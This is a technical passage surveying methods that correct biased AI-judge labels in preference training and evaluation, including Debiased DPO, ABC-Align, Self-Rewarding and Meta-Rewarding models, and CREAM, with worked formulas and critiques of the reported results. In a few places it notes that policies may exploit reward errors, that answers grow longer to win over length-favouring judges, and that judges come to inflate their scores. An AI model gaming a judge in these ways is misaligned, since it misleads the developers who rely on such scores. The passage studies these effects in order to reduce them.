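More judge labels would hardly help. Even with an unlimited number, the corrected estimate can be at most as precise as one from a human sample $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as large, where $\rho$ is the correlation between judge and human labels. In the example, $\rho^2$ is one third, so the limit is 1.5 times, and 10,000 judge labels already come close to it. At Lambert's prices, those labels could cost up to $100, about as much as the 100 human labels they replace would cost at $1 each. The correction saves more money when human labels cost $10 each, or when the developer needs the judge's labels anyway.

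The agreement rate is a poor guide to this saving. Suppose people and the judge each prefer A in 90% of pairs, but choose independently of each other. They will agree 82% of the time, and the judge will have no average bias. But the judge's labels don't help predict which pairs people will decide for A and which for B, so $\rho$ is zero and there is no saving.

The correction also depends on how the developer picks the human sample. The targeted labels from the previous section are unsuitable, because a judge makes more mistakes on pairs chosen for looking doubtful. Weights can correct for this if the developer picks pairs at random with unequal but known probabilities. A pair that had a 10% chance of selection then counts ten times as much as one that was certain to be selected. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) use such probabilities to divide a budget between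 exact human labels and a cheaper task, in which a person says which of two AI labels is closer to the truth. They find that if exact labels make up a negligible share of the data, the estimate does not converge to the right value, however much other data there is.

### Debiased DPO: correcting the loss

We can't tell from the corrected figure of 62% which of the judge's 10,000 labels are wrong, and a policy is trained on individual labels. But the training loss is also an average over pairs, so the same correction applies to it. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) use this to build Debiased DPO in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*.

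For a pair of answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, let $m$ be the bracket from the DPO loss, with $y_1$ in the place of the preferred answer. The loss $\ell$ is $-\log\sigma(m)$ if the label favours $y_1$ and $-\log\sigma(-m)$ if it favours $y_2$. Write $\hat z$ for the judge's label and $z$ for the human one. Debiased DPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\big[\ell_j(\hat z_j) - \ell_j(z_j)\big]$$

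If we ignore the weights $w_j$ for now, the first sum estimates the loss under the judge's labels. The second uses pairs that have both kinds of label to estimate how much that loss differs from the loss under human labels. Subtracting the second from the first gives an unbiased estimate of the loss if people had labelled every pair.

The bracket is zero when the judge and the person agree. Suppose instead that the judge chooses $y_1$, the person chooses $y_2$, and $m$ is 0.5. The loss is 0.47 under the judge's label and 0.97 under the human one, so the bracket is −0.5, and subtracting it adds 0.5 to the total. With these choices, the bracket is $-m$ for any $m$, because $-\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m) = -m$. Each disagreement therefore adds a term to the loss equal to the policy's margin in favour of the judge's choice, and training reduces that margin.

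Ordinary DPO pushes less on a pair as the policy gets it right, but here the push stays equally strong. A policy that memorised the disputed pairs could therefore keep lowering this part of the loss without limit. Xia and colleagues exclude this in their proofs by assuming bounded rewards, but in practice a developer with very few human labels would have to watch for it.

#### Reweighting answers from another source

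The human labels often come from an existing dataset, whose answers some other model or person wrote, while the judge labels fresh answers from the model under training. A judge's bias on one kind of answer may differ from its bias on the other. The weight $w_j$ corrects for this:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{AI}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{Hum}}(y_1\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{AI}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{Hum}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

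Here $\pi_{\mathrm{AI}}$ is the model that wrote the answers in the judge's pool, and $\pi_{\mathrm{Hum}}$ is the source of the answers that people labelled. A pair has a weight of 4 if $\pi_{\mathrm{AI}}$ is twice as likely as $\pi_{\mathrm{Hum}}$ to produce each of its two answers, and a weight of 1/4 if it is half as likely to produce each.

The weights make the average over the human-labelled pairs match the average over the judge's pool. Multiplying by $\pi_{\mathrm{AI}}/\pi_{\mathrm{Hum}}$ replaces each answer's probability of entering the human dataset with its probability of entering the judge's pool. This fails for kinds of answers that the human dataset never contains, because there are no examples to weight.

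The true probabilities are usually unknown, so Xia and colleagues train a classifier to predict which source a pair came from. If the sources are the same size, a pair with an 80% predicted probability of coming from the judge's pool gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4.

Their theory also gives a rough rule for how many human labels the correction needs. The part of the error bound that comes from the human sample depends on the rate at which the judge and the annotators disagree, divided by the number of human labels, so a judge that disagrees half as often needs about half as many labels. Random mistakes by the annotators increase the number needed because they raise the disagreement rate. If a judge is wrong on 20% of pairs and annotators are independently wrong on 25%, as the earlier estimate for crowdworkers suggests, they disagree on 35%.

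#### Results with a stand-in for people

The summarization test used the TL;DR data. Claude Haiku 5.5 provided the target labels, which stood in for human labels. Xia and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, as the biased judge and adjusted its verdicts to favour longer summaries. It then agreed with the target labels only 63.1% of the time. Claude Haiku 5.5 also compared the trained policies' summaries with the dataset's reference summaries on 5,888 prompts. The second evaluator was gpt-6-luna, an OpenAI model not used in training.

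With target labels on 20% of the data, ordinary DPO on the mixed labels reached a win rate of 71.8%, and Debiased DPO reached 74.6%. DPO with clean target labels throughout reached 81.6%. The correction therefore closed a little over a quarter of the gap. The table shows what happened with other amounts, out of a fixed pool of 14,764 prompts. The first figure in each cell is the win rate according to Haiku, and the one in brackets is the win rate according to gpt-6-luna:

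| Share with target labels | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.1% (69.5%) | 69.5% (69.9%) |
| 10% | 67.9% (70.3%) | 73.4% (72.5%) |
| 20% | 71.8% (71.9%) | 74.6% (74.1%) |
| 30% | 72.5% (72.9%) | 76.3% (74.8%) |
| 100% | 81.6% (77.2%) | no correction needed |

Debiased DPO with 10% target labels did about as well as ordinary DPO with 30%, so in this test the correction reduced the number of target labels needed by roughly two thirds. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.1 or 1.2 points, which covers only the choice of test prompts. Every policy was trained once, so the table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. With 5% target labels, the second evaluator found practically no difference.

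Reweighting mattered much less than the correction itself. With all the weights set to 1, Debiased DPO still reached 74.0%.

In the dialogue test, the judge favoured answers that it would have been likely to write itself. Debiased DPO raised the win rate from 57.0% to 59.7% according to Haiku and from 53.8% to 55.4% according to gpt-6-luna, with margins of error of 1.9 points. Haiku again supplied the target labels. In a third test, on writing positive film reviews, a sentiment classifier supplied the target labels.

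No person labelled anything for these comparisons. They show that the method can pull a policy towards a chosen labeller's preferences, but a model is probably a more consistent labeller than a group of crowdworkers. The researchers also deliberately gave the judges large biases. A strong modern judge would have less bias to correct, and noisier human labels would make that bias harder to detect.

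#### DIPO: dropping the Bradley-Terry model

Xia and colleagues' second method, Debiased Identity Preference Optimization (DIPO), drops DPO's assumption that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula. It maximises the probability that people prefer the policy's answer to the reference model's, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference. The judge estimates this probability from fresh answers at every step, and the human-labelled pairs correct the estimate, as in the example with 70% and 62%.

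On summaries, DIPO raised the win rate from 65.6% to 69.8% according to Haiku but lowered it from 67.7% to 67.0% according to gpt-6-luna. A variant called DIPO+, which adds a term based on the human labels alone, raised the win rates to 75.8% and 72.2%. But the extra term also halves the effective strength of the penalty, as Xia and colleagues point out, so some of that gain may come from letting the policy move further.

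DIPO's weights are also harder to handle because they compare the probabilities of whole answers under a policy that keeps changing. The researchers clipped the weights to between 0.8 and 1.25, which keeps training stable but lets them adjust only slightly for differences between the answers.

### Why a weak judge saves at most half the labels

The limit of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ depends on how large $\rho$ can be. Dorner and colleagues answer this for the case where a developer most wants help, which is evaluating a new model that is at least as good as the judge.

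In their setting, each of the model's answers has a true score of 1 or 0, for example right or wrong, and the model's average true score is $b$. The judge gives each answer its own score of 1 or 0, which agrees with the true one at a rate $AG$. People supply true scores for $n$ random answers that the judge has scored too, and the judge scores any number of others. The theorem states that

$$0.5 \le AG \le b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \rho^2 \le \tfrac12$$

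so no unbiased method can be more precise than simply collecting $2n$ true scores. In other words, when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, debiasing cannot cut the number of human labels by more than half.

The proof has two parts. The first uses the Cramér-Rao bound, a standard lower limit on the variance of an unbiased estimate. For scores of this kind, the bound equals the variance of prediction-powered inference with the best weight, so no unbiased estimate can have lower variance unless it also models how the scores depend on the prompt.

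The second part limits the correlation. Dorner and colleagues prove this limit twice, and the shorter proof starts by replacing each of the judge's verdicts with the probability that an answer with that verdict is right. If 90% of the answers that the judge approves are right, each approval becomes $r = 0.9$. The true score is then 1 with probability $r$, which gives a squared error of $(1-r)^2$, and 0 with probability $1-r$, which gives $r^2$. The expected squared error is therefore $r(1-r)$.

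Now define the soft agreement $SO$ as the average probability that $r$ gives to the true score. It equals the average of $r^2 + (1-r)^2$, which is 1 minus twice the average squared error. The squared correlation is the share of the true scores' variance, $b(1-b)$, that the judge explains:

$$\rho^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error}}{b(1-b)} = 1 - \frac{1-SO}{2b(1-b)}$$

If $AG$ lies between 0.5 and $b$, a further calculation shows that $SO$ is at most $b$ as well. Then $1-SO$ is at least $1-b$, and

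$$\rho^2 \le 1 - \frac{1}{2b} \le \frac12$$

The middle expression shows that the effective number of human labels is at most $2b$ times the actual number. This limit is 1.8 times for a model that is right 90% of the time, and it approaches 2 only as the model approaches 100% accuracy.

The condition makes most sense for questions with right answers, where one can compare the judge's accuracy with the model's, and fits win rates less well. In the earlier example, the judge agreed with people on 80% of pairs while A won 60%, so the theorem doesn't apply, though the gain was still only 1.5 times. A more general version covers judges that are better than the model: if the judge makes at least $\varepsilon$ times as many errors as the model, the gain is at most $2/\varepsilon$. A judge with half the model's error rate could therefore, in principle, cut the number of human labels needed to a quarter.

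In tests on existing benchmarks, the gains were usually smaller than the theory allows. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the factor exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor somewhat. Llama 3.1 405B then exceeded a factor of two when it judged a smaller Llama model that was 5% less accurate, but not when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

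The theorem applies to evaluation and does not limit what AI labels can contribute to training. An evaluation estimates one number, and once the judge has scored enough answers, scoring more adds nothing. A policy has to learn how to behave on many kinds of prompts, so even imperfect labels on new prompts can teach it something. The theorem also covers only unbiased methods, and a developer may accept a small bias for a more precise estimate.

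### ABC-Align: accepting some bias

Part of the mathematics does carry over to training. At each step, the model computes a gradient, the direction in which to change its parameters, by averaging over a batch of pairs. PP-SSL, which Shoham and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the prediction-powered correction to this average:

$$g = g_H + \lambda\,(G_J - g_J)$$

Here $g_H$ is the gradient from human labels on $n$ pairs, $g_J$ is the gradient from the judge's labels on the same pairs, and $G_J$ is the gradient from the judge's labels on a much larger batch. The formula has the same form as 60% + λ(70% − 68%). PP-SSL adjusts $\lambda$ during training to reduce the variance.

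The result is unbiased for any $\lambda$, but its error has a floor. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single pair's gradient under human labels, $\sigma_J^2$ its variance under the judge's labels, and $C$ the covariance between the two. Even with the best $\lambda$ and unlimited judge labels, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{S}{n}, \qquad S = \sigma^2 - \frac{C^2}{\sigma_J^2}$$

$S$ is the part of the variation in human-label gradients that the judge's labels cannot predict. Only the $n$ human-labelled pairs contain information about it, so a larger judge batch cannot reduce it.

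ABC-Align, which Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, proposed in September 2026, gets below this floor by giving the human gradient a weight $a$ that can be less than 1:

$$g = a\,g_H + b\,G_J + (1-a-b)\,g_J$$

Setting $a = 1$ gives PP-SSL, while $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ means training on the judge's labels alone. If $B$ is the size of the difference between the average gradients under the two kinds of labels, the combined gradient has a bias of $(1-a)B$. With the best $b$ and a very large judge batch, the expected squared error is

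$$(1-a)^2B^2 + a^2\,\frac{S}{n}$$

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the random error. Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives the optimal weights and the lowest error:

$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}, \qquad b^* = (1-a^*) + a^*\frac{C}{\sigma_J^2}, \qquad \text{error} = a^*\,\frac{S}{n}$$

For example, suppose both variances are 1, the covariance is 0.6 and $n$ is 32. Then $S$ is 0.64, and the floor $S/n$ is 0.02. Training on the human labels alone would give an error of 1/32, or about 0.031. If the judge is fairly good, with $B^2 = 0.005$, the best $a$ is 0.2, $b$ is 0.92, and the error is 0.004, a fifth of the floor. The judge's labels alone would give 0.005, so the human labels contribute little here. If the judge is badly biased, with $B^2 = 0.08$, then $a$ rises to 0.8 and the error to 0.016. The method helps most between these two cases. When $B^2$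 equals the floor of 0.02, mixing halves the error of either source.

This calculation covers only one step. Over a whole run, independent random errors tend to cancel, whereas a bias keeps pushing in the same direction. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge that some bias can persist and describe a variant in which it fades over time. However, their theory assumes a fresh human-labelled batch at every step. A developer with few labels has to reuse them, so that sample's errors also persist, and PP-SSL loses some of its advantage.

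The true bias and variances are also unknown. To estimate them, the program splits the human-labelled batch in half and, for each half, subtracts the judge's gradient from the human gradient. The judge is probably biased if the two differences point the same way, whereas unrelated differences are probably noise.

#### Results for three kinds of training

In their reward-model experiments, Frankel and colleagues trained only the scoring layer on top of a frozen Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using about 80,000 pairs from Skywork. They kept the true labels on 1%, 5% or 10% of the pairs and randomly flipped each of the other labels with a probability of 5%, 10% or 20% to imitate an imperfect teacher. ABC-Align had the highest pairwise accuracy in all nine settings. In the hardest setting, with 1% true labels and 20% flips, it reached 77%, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for training on the true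 labels alone.

In the DPO test, all the parameters of Llama-3.2-3B were trained on about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with 10% of the labels flipped. With true labels on 5% of the pairs, the policy ordered 72% of held-out pairs correctly with ABC-Align, 69% with PP-SSL, 67% with simple pooling of all labels and 64% with the true labels alone. With true labels on 30% of the pairs, these figures rose to 75%, 72%, 70% and 68%. ABC-Align therefore did better with 5% true labels than training on the true labels alone did with 30%.

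The last test used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Here it sampled eight answers to each school maths problem. A program checked the final answers to some problems, and a reward model scored the answers to the rest. The policy solved 72.1% of new problems when the program checked answers to 5% of the training problems, and 75.2% when it checked answers to 30%. PP-SSL scored 1.5 to 2 points lower.

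Models produced the "human" labels in UltraFeedback and in part of Skywork. The maths test needs a known answer to each problem but no preference judgements.

#### Reasons for doubt

Random flips are easy to handle because they do not favour long answers or any other feature. They make the judge less reliable, but they mostly average out over tens of thousands of pairs. A teacher with a 10% flip rate also matches the reference labels 90% of the time, far more often than people usually agree with one another. Simple pooling's poor result with 20% flips is a little surprising, since a single scoring layer should learn well from nearly 80,000 labels when four fifths of them are correct.

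Frankel and colleagues did run one test with real teachers, on the reward-model task with 5% true labels:

| Teacher | Agreement with true labels | True labels only | Pooled labels | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B reward model | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B reward model | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large reward model | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
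| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

The last teacher was no better than chance, yet it raised ABC-Align's accuracy from 66% to 71%. PP-SSL gained nothing from it, as expected. Frankel and colleagues explain that ABC-Align shifts weight back to the true labels when the teacher is poor. That could explain why accuracy would stay at 66%, but not why it rose to 71%.

Mixing in other gradients may have kept the model from overfitting its few true labels. This is plausible because the scoring layer has about 3,000 weights and trained on only roughly 3,900 pairs. If so, about half of the ten-point gain with the best teacher might not come from the teacher's labels, and a developer could perhaps get that half by stopping training earlier. A comparison with a carefully regularised model trained on the true labels alone would settle this. The table also shows a better result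 with the 74% teacher than with the 82% one, which suggests that differences of a few points are within the noise.

Some of the accuracies seem inconsistent. In the main comparison, ABC-Align reached 77% with 1% true labels and 20% flips. In a separate experiment on the same task, it reached only about 68% with 5% true labels and 10% flips, which should be an easier setting. The experiments may have differed in training length or some other way, but until someone explains the nine-point gap, the exact size of the gains deserves little trust.

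The second experiment is still informative because it also included a range of fixed weights. The best fixed mixture that allowed bias reached about 69%, and the best unbiased one about 67%. With automatic tuning, ABC-Align reached 68% but PP-SSL fell to 64%. Allowing bias therefore raised the score by about two points, and much of the rest of ABC-Align's lead arose because automatic tuning missed PP-SSL's best setting.

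### Removing length bias without human labels

Xu, Zeng and colleagues showed in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (July 2026) that a judge's own comparisons do not contain the information needed to correct its bias, even when the type of bias is known. Many judges favour long answers, for example, but a developer cannot replace the human sample by adding a length term to the Bradley-Terry model, estimating it from those comparisons and subtracting it.

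Suppose the judge's log-odds for answer $a$ over answer $b$ are

$$(\theta_a - \theta_b) + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa$$

where $\theta$ is an answer's quality, $x$ its length, $c$ the strength of the length bias and $\kappa$ a preference for the answer shown first. Now lower $c$ by some amount $\delta$ and raise each answer's quality by $\delta x$. The two changes cancel, and every predicted comparison stays the same. If the judge favours a long answer by 1, the long answer may be better by 1, or the two may be equally good and the judge may have a length bias of 1. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help. When the researchers increased their number 26-fold, the data still fitted every value of $c$ equally well. Position bias is different, because showing the same two answers in both orders reveals it.

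Any estimate of length bias from such data therefore rests on an assumption, usually that length and quality are unrelated. Where this is false, the correction also removes real differences in quality from the scores. On SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings, longer summaries tended to be better, and the correction reduced the share of the truly best summaries that the judge's ranking recovered from 52% to 43%. On Nectar, whose reference rankings come from GPT-4, the share fell from 58% to 52%. In simulations, the correction began to do harm once the correlation between length and quality exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the setting.

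LLMBar shows the opposite case. Some of its pairs are designed so that the worse answer looks more attractive. On one group of these, correcting for length and formatting raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the human verdicts from 58% to 86%. But the researchers used human verdicts to fit that correction, so this gain also depended on human labels.

A developer can sometimes measure length bias without human labels by writing a short and a long version of the same content and having the judge compare them. Since the content is identical, the judge's preference for the long version is a direct measure of the bias. This works for answers that the developer can rewrite, but it is impractical for a large existing dataset.

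A cheaper precaution is to collect a few trusted labels and apply the length correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one. With 10 or more trusted labels, this check never allowed a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. However, the trials covered only 60 sets of answers, so the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. With 40 trusted labels, the check allowed the correction in only 59% of the cases where length was misleading the judge.

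## Self-Rewarding Language Models: a model that scores its own answers

A small human sample measures the bias of only one judge, so a new judge needs a new sample. In self-rewarding training, the policy writes answers, scores them and trains on the scores, so the judge changes every round. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* to overcome a limit of RLHF, where the reward model usually stays frozen while the policy improves. They reasoned that judging answers is a form of instruction following, so training that makes a model better at following instructions may also make it a better judge.

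### One round of training

Yuan and colleagues began with Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta. They used supervised fine-tuning to train it to act as an assistant, with 3,200 example answers, and to grade answers, with 1,630 scoring examples. In each round of self-rewarding, a separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, is given eight examples and writes new prompts. The model being trained then samples four answers to each prompt and grades them one at a time.

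The grading prompt gives an answer up to five points: one for being relevant, one for covering a substantial part of the question, one for dealing usefully with its basic elements, one for being clear, well organised and written as an AI assistant would write it, and one for expert quality with nothing superfluous. The policy writes a justification of up to 100 words, then the score. Because scores vary between attempts, the policy grades each answer three times and the program averages the results.

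Suppose one answer gets 4, 4 and 5, a second gets 4, 4 and 4, a third gets 3, 4 and 4, and the last gets 2, 3 and 3. The averages are 4.33, 4.00, 3.67 and 2.67. The first and last answers become a preference pair, and the other two go unused. If the highest and lowest averages are equal, the program discards the prompt. DPO on the pairs produces a new policy, which writes and grades the answers for the next round. The first round yielded 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

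The wording of the grading prompt strongly affected how often the model's grades matched human rankings. Before the model had seen any scoring examples, they matched on 65.1% of pairs with this prompt, but on only 26.6% with another five-point prompt that described each score as a separate category.

Training on the losing answers mattered too. When Yuan and colleagues instead added 11,254 answers with a perfect score to the supervised fine-tuning data, the resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the original fine-tuned model and lost 30%. In SSPO, imitating extra answers produced nearly all of the gain, but those answers came from outside the policy, and a model has little to learn from imitating what it already writes.

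### The human work that remains

Volunteers for the OpenAssistant project wrote the 3,200 example answers, and other volunteers' rankings put them first among the answers to their prompts. The scoring examples also depend on human rankings, because the researchers had the fine-tuned model grade answers that people had ranked and kept its justifications and scores only where the scores matched the human order. People had ranked just under three answers per prompt in the test portion of this data, so the 1,630 scoring examples probably cover fewer than 600 prompts.

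Without that small set, the model often failed to give a score in the required format, and the scores it did give typically converged to 4. The two rounds then produced only 541 and 429 usable pairs, and the resulting policies lagged far behind.

Human judgement also entered through other models. Meta had trained Llama 2-Chat, which wrote the prompts, on more than a million human annotations. But Llama 2-Chat supplied no answers or grades, and in a small check the self-rewarding models could write new prompts themselves. Claude 2 was more important because the researchers used its verdicts to decide when to stop training. Every 200 steps, it compared the policy's latest answers with earlier ones on 253 prompts. An outside judge thus guarded against overtraining, when a policy is most likely to exploit errors in its reward.

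### Results on Llama 2 70B

The table compares three models. The first had only supervised fine-tuning, so the results cover two rounds of self-rewarding. The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge and no correction for length. The last column gives pairwise accuracy against human rankings.

| Model | Win rate | Average answer length (characters) | Agreement with human rankings |
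|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on example answers only | not reported | not reported | 65.1% |
| Iteration 1: scoring examples added | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| Iteration 2: one self-rewarding round | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| Iteration 3: two self-rewarding rounds | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

On a separate set of 256 prompts, GPT-4 preferred the third model's answer to the second's in 47.7% of cases and the second's in 12.5%, and the rest were ties. The researchers also judged answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and found the same trend. This gives some protection against bias in GPT-4's judgments, but 50 prompts is a small sample and the researchers were judging their own method.

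The win rate doubled, but answers became 2.3 times as long, and GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers when it acts as a judge. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) later replicated the method on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Over three rounds, its raw win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4% and its answers grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters, but its length-controlled win rate only rose from 23.5% to 24.0%. Almost all of the apparent gain came from length. Llama 2 70B was a stronger judge and may have gained more in substance, but its raw win rates can't show whether it did.

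Most of the improvement in judging came from the human-filtered scoring examples, which raised agreement by 13.6 points. Self-rewarding added 3 points on a test set of only 541 answers. People wrote those answers, so the test does not measure how accurately the model grades its own.

Yuan and colleagues found no improvement on mathematics and logical reasoning in AlpacaEval. On MT-Bench, the average score for maths, code and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17 out of 10, while the average for the other categories rose from 8.55 to 9.10. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. The researchers attribute the weak results to the OpenAssistant prompts, which contain little reasoning, and suggest that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

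### Why a model can learn from its own scores

Judging an answer is often easier than writing it. A language model chooses each word before it has written the rest, but a judge can check the finished answer against a list of criteria. A model that sometimes leaves half of a question unanswered may still detect the omission when it grades the answer. The additive grading prompt helps because it splits a hard judgement into several easier ones.

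The judge can also be fairly inaccurate, because the method uses only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of several answers. For example, if the quality of a model's answers is normally distributed and its scores have a correlation of 0.3 with true quality, it will order about 60% of randomly chosen pairs correctly. But the highest-scoring of four answers will be better than the lowest-scoring about 67% of the time, and with seven answers this rises to about 72%.

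Measurements in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up from Meta, Berkeley and New York University, fit this pattern. An 8-billion-parameter model agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4% of ordinary pairs of answers and on 64.5% of pairs made from its own highest- and lowest-scoring answers out of seven. The comparison is loose because the two sets contain different pairs.

None of this helps when judging an answer requires knowledge the model lacks. If the model has learned a false statement, it may repeat that statement in all four answers and mark none of them down for it. The same can happen with a wrong method for a maths problem.

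### Why the scores bunch together

As answers improve, more of them meet every criterion on the five-point scale, and the remaining differences are too small for whole-number scores to capture. Suppose the judge gives a very good answer 5 points 90% of the time and a slightly worse one 5 points 80% of the time, and otherwise gives 4. With one score each, the two answers tie 74% of the time. The better answer scores higher in 18% of cases and the worse one in 8%, so nearly a third of the labels left after dropping ties are wrong. Averaging more scores reduces both problems but takes more computation.

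The same difficulty affects reinforcement learning that compares each answer's reward with the average for its prompt. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training models for professional work such as drafting, points out that a group of answers with equal rewards contributes nothing to the update. If the rewards differ only because the judge is inconsistent, they add only noise. The developers therefore measure whether a judge can distinguish stable differences between answers from random variation in its scores.

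Training can also make a judge give higher scores to answers of the same quality. In Meta-Rewarding, the researchers had successive versions of the judge score the same kind of answers, all written by the original model. The average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 after two rounds, even though the answers had not improved.

### Meta-Rewarding: judging the judgements

Ordinary self-rewarding trains the model on answers but never directly on grading. Meta-Rewarding adds a third role, in which the model compares two of its own written judgements and picks the one that applies the grading criteria more accurately. Better judgements should then produce better preference pairs for training the model to answer.

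The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, and trained it further on the scoring examples that Yuan and colleagues had built. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and graded each answer 11 times. For each prompt, the researchers took the answer whose scores varied most, since the model's judgements of it were the least certain. The model then compared the 11 judgements of that answer in up to 55 pairs, each in both orders.

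Wins count for more in the position where they are rarer, which counters position bias. If the judgement shown first wins 60% of the time, each of its wins counts 0.4 and each win by the judgement shown second counts 0.6. A Bradley-Terry model turns the weighted results into one rating per judgement. The judgements with the highest and lowest ratings form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on these pairs together with the usual pairs of answers.

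A separate rule limits the length of answers. If the scores for one prompt range from 3.8 to 4.8 and the tolerance is 0.4 of that range, answers that score at least 4.4 count as equally good, and the shortest becomes the winner. Answers that score at most 4.2 count as equally bad, and the longest becomes the loser.

After four rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, while average length grew only from 1,899 to 2,003 characters. Self-rewarding with the length rule but no training on judgements reached 35.5%, so the length rule and ordinary self-rewarding account for most of the gain. On Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts, the scores were 29.1% with training on judgements and 27.3% without it. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the benefit of the third role is less certain there.

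The third role chose the judgement that gave the higher score 63% of the time before training and 98% of the time after one round. This bias explains why the judge gave such high scores. When two judgements gave the same score, the third role also increasingly chose whichever came first. The researchers stopped training the judge after two rounds and continued training only on pairs of answers. By the fourth round, the judge's agreement with GPT-4 on its own best and worst answers was 64.5%, almost the same as the 64.4% that self-rewarding reached without the third role.

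### CREAM: comparing successive versions of the judge

In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) look for unreliable labels by checking whether the previous version of the model would have given the same ones. They used Llama models of about 7 billion parameters, which graded answers poorly when given a prompt like the one above, so they scored answers with DPO's implicit reward instead, as in SPA.

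The policy writes five answers to each prompt. The current model and its predecessor each rank them, and the program counts how many of the ten possible pairs both put in the same order. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of rank agreement, turns this into a consistency rate $C$:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}, \qquad C = \frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

If the two models agree on eight pairs and disagree on two, $\tau$ is 0.6 and $C$ is 0.8. Training then uses the current model's best answer $y^+$ and worst answer $y^-$ in both orders:

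$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y^+ \succ y^-) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y^- \succ y^+)$$

This works like the soft labels in Constitutional AI, with $C$ as the label in favour of $y^+$. At $C = 0.5$, the policy learns no preference.

Wang and colleagues' algorithm averages $C$ over all prompts and applies the same value to every pair. It therefore adjusts the overall confidence of the training without separating good labels from bad ones, although they describe the method as learning less from pairs on which the two models disagree.

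They tested the method on five benchmarks with known answers, covering science, common sense and school maths. The training prompts came partly from the same benchmarks, with the answers removed. The table gives average accuracy after two rounds:

| Training | Llama-3 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 80.2% | 49.4% |
| Self-rewarding, hard labels | 80.7% | 40.1% |
| Self-rewarding, fixed soft labels | 81.3% | 50.0% |
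| CREAM | 83.4% | 50.5% |
| External reward model plus correct answers | 82.1% | 59.4% |

Plain self-rewarding badly damaged the weaker model, Llama-2. CREAM prevented this but improved Llama-2 by only about a point, while outside information improved it by ten. A fixed amount of softening did nearly as well as CREAM on Llama-2, though the researchers had to search for the right value. On Llama-3, CREAM beat the external reward model, whose policy had lost some accuracy in its second round.

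Successive versions of the model share a bias, so their agreement does not show that their labels are right. In the second round $C$ reached 0.92, so the labels were almost hard again.

### Making two internal judges agree

A self-rewarding model can score answers through its response to a grading prompt or through the implicit reward that DPO creates. Zhou and colleagues compared the two methods during self-rewarding training on Mistral-7B and found that they disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance. This suggests that at least one of the methods was close to useless on those pairs.

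Their method consults both judges at every training step. The grading prompt comes in two wordings, each with the answers in both orders, and the program averages the four results. The model trains on a pair with DPO only if both judges prefer the same answer. A second loss pushes the judges towards agreement whenever one of them is more than 70% confident. If the confident judge's probabilities are $P$ and the other's are $Q$, that loss is

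$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) + H(Q) = -\sum_i Q_i \log P_i$$

where $H(Q)$ is the entropy of $Q$, a measure of its uncertainty, and $P$ stays fixed. Suppose the confident judge gives the first answer an 80% chance of being better. If $q$ is the other judge's probability for that answer, the loss is $0.22q + 1.61(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = 1$. The formula thus pushes the less confident judge all the way to certainty instead of to 80%. As with hard pseudo-labels, this strengthens a mistake as readily as a correct judgement.

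Even so, the new method gave the best results of those they tried. After three rounds, it had raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate from 10.8% to 24.9%, compared with 10.7% for self-rewarding with a grading prompt, 14.2% for self-rewarding with the implicit reward, and 15.9% for training with an external Skywork reward model. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, it raised the rate from 22.1% to 35.0%.

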